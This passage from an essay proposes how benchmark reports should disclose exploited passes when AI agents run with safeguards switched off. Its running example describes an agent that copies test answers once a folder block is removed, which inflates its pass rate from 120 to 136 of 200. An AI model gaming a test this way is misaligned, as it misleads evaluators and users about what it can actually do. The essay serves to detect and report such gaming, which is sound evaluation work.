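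None of this justifies leaving out the numbers. A rival learns nothing about how a system works from its exploited share. An outside body could read a random sample of the transcripts in confidence and publish only the number of exploits. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government program, launched in July 2026, that already tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The program began with models that handle images and text, but an institution that can keep test data secret could presumably keep transcripts secret too. The outside body should not depend on the developer for its income, because it would then have a reason to count leniently.

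For filters on released models, a more serious worry is that the row without the safeguard reveals a dangerous ability. If a table shows that a model builds working attacks twice as well with its filters off, criminals learn how much they would gain by getting past them. The worry doesn't apply to the 200-task example, because nobody can do harm by knowing that an agent copies test answers.

Anthropic has published such scores for several tests, presumably because it thinks a score is of little use to someone without access to the model. That seems right for most coding and science benchmarks. For weapons tests, a developer could give regulators the exact scores and tell the public only whether the unfiltered model crossed a threshold fixed in advance. Developers can already use the EU's model reports to give regulators these scores. The public row should then state that the developer ran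 the test and withheld the score, because a blank cell wouldn't show whether the test had been run.

Finally, many readers want one number and will ignore the rest of the table. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. We can't expect all of them to compare counting rules. Reports should give them the solve rate of the configuration that ships, which is 59% in the example. NIST's *Background* to its study of cheating points out that scoring that allows loopholes penalizes models that follow the intent of the instructions. Ranking by solve rate removes most of that penalty.

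Where exploits are common, a solve rate from an open harness can be far too low, so a leaderboard that shows a single number should take it from a run with the exploit closed. If nobody has audited the passes, the leaderboard can still show the pass rate, as long as it labels the score unaudited.

Even with a good choice of number to report, a developer that reports an audited 59% will rank below a rival that reports an unaudited 68% for an equally good system. Few companies will volunteer to disclose if it lowers their rank. A leaderboard can remove this disadvantage by ranking audited and unaudited scores separately, or by auditing a random sample of every developer's passes itself.

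### A smaller version for papers with little money

A student with one graphics card lacks the resources for repeated runs, a calibrated judge or a third party to hold transcripts. A smaller version of the standard provides most of the benefit with much less work. It requires the number of runs and passes in each row, the number of exploits in 30 random passes from each row, and a sentence naming the recommended version and the reason for it. For a table with two rows, the student reads 60 transcripts, which takes about ten hours at ten minutes each.

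Checking 30 passes is enough to reveal a large problem. In the example, 30 of the 136 passes without the safeguard are exploits, so a sample of 30 would contain six or seven on average. Even a sample of ten would include at least one exploit more than 90% of the time. But the estimate is rough. If the author finds seven exploits in 30 passes, the true share of exploited passes could be from about 12% to 41%, which puts the solve rate between 40% and 60%. That range is too wide to show which version solves more tasks, but it is reason enough not to treat the 68% as an improvement.

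The disclosure would fit in a footnote: "Removing the folder block raised the pass count from 120 to 136 of 200. The author read 30 random passes from each version and found no exploits with the block and 7 without it. The author recommends keeping the block, because much of the gain may come from copied tests." If the author could not run the second version, a row marked "not run" is better than no row, as Verma's table of unfinished ablations showed.

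Conferences could easily ask for this. NeurIPS would only need to add one question to its checklist, such as whether the paper reports exploited passes for every safeguard that the authors switched off. Authors could answer "no" and give a reason, as they can now for missing error bars. The same question would suit the templates in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which were drafted for NIST. Companies that use those templates could easily afford the full version.
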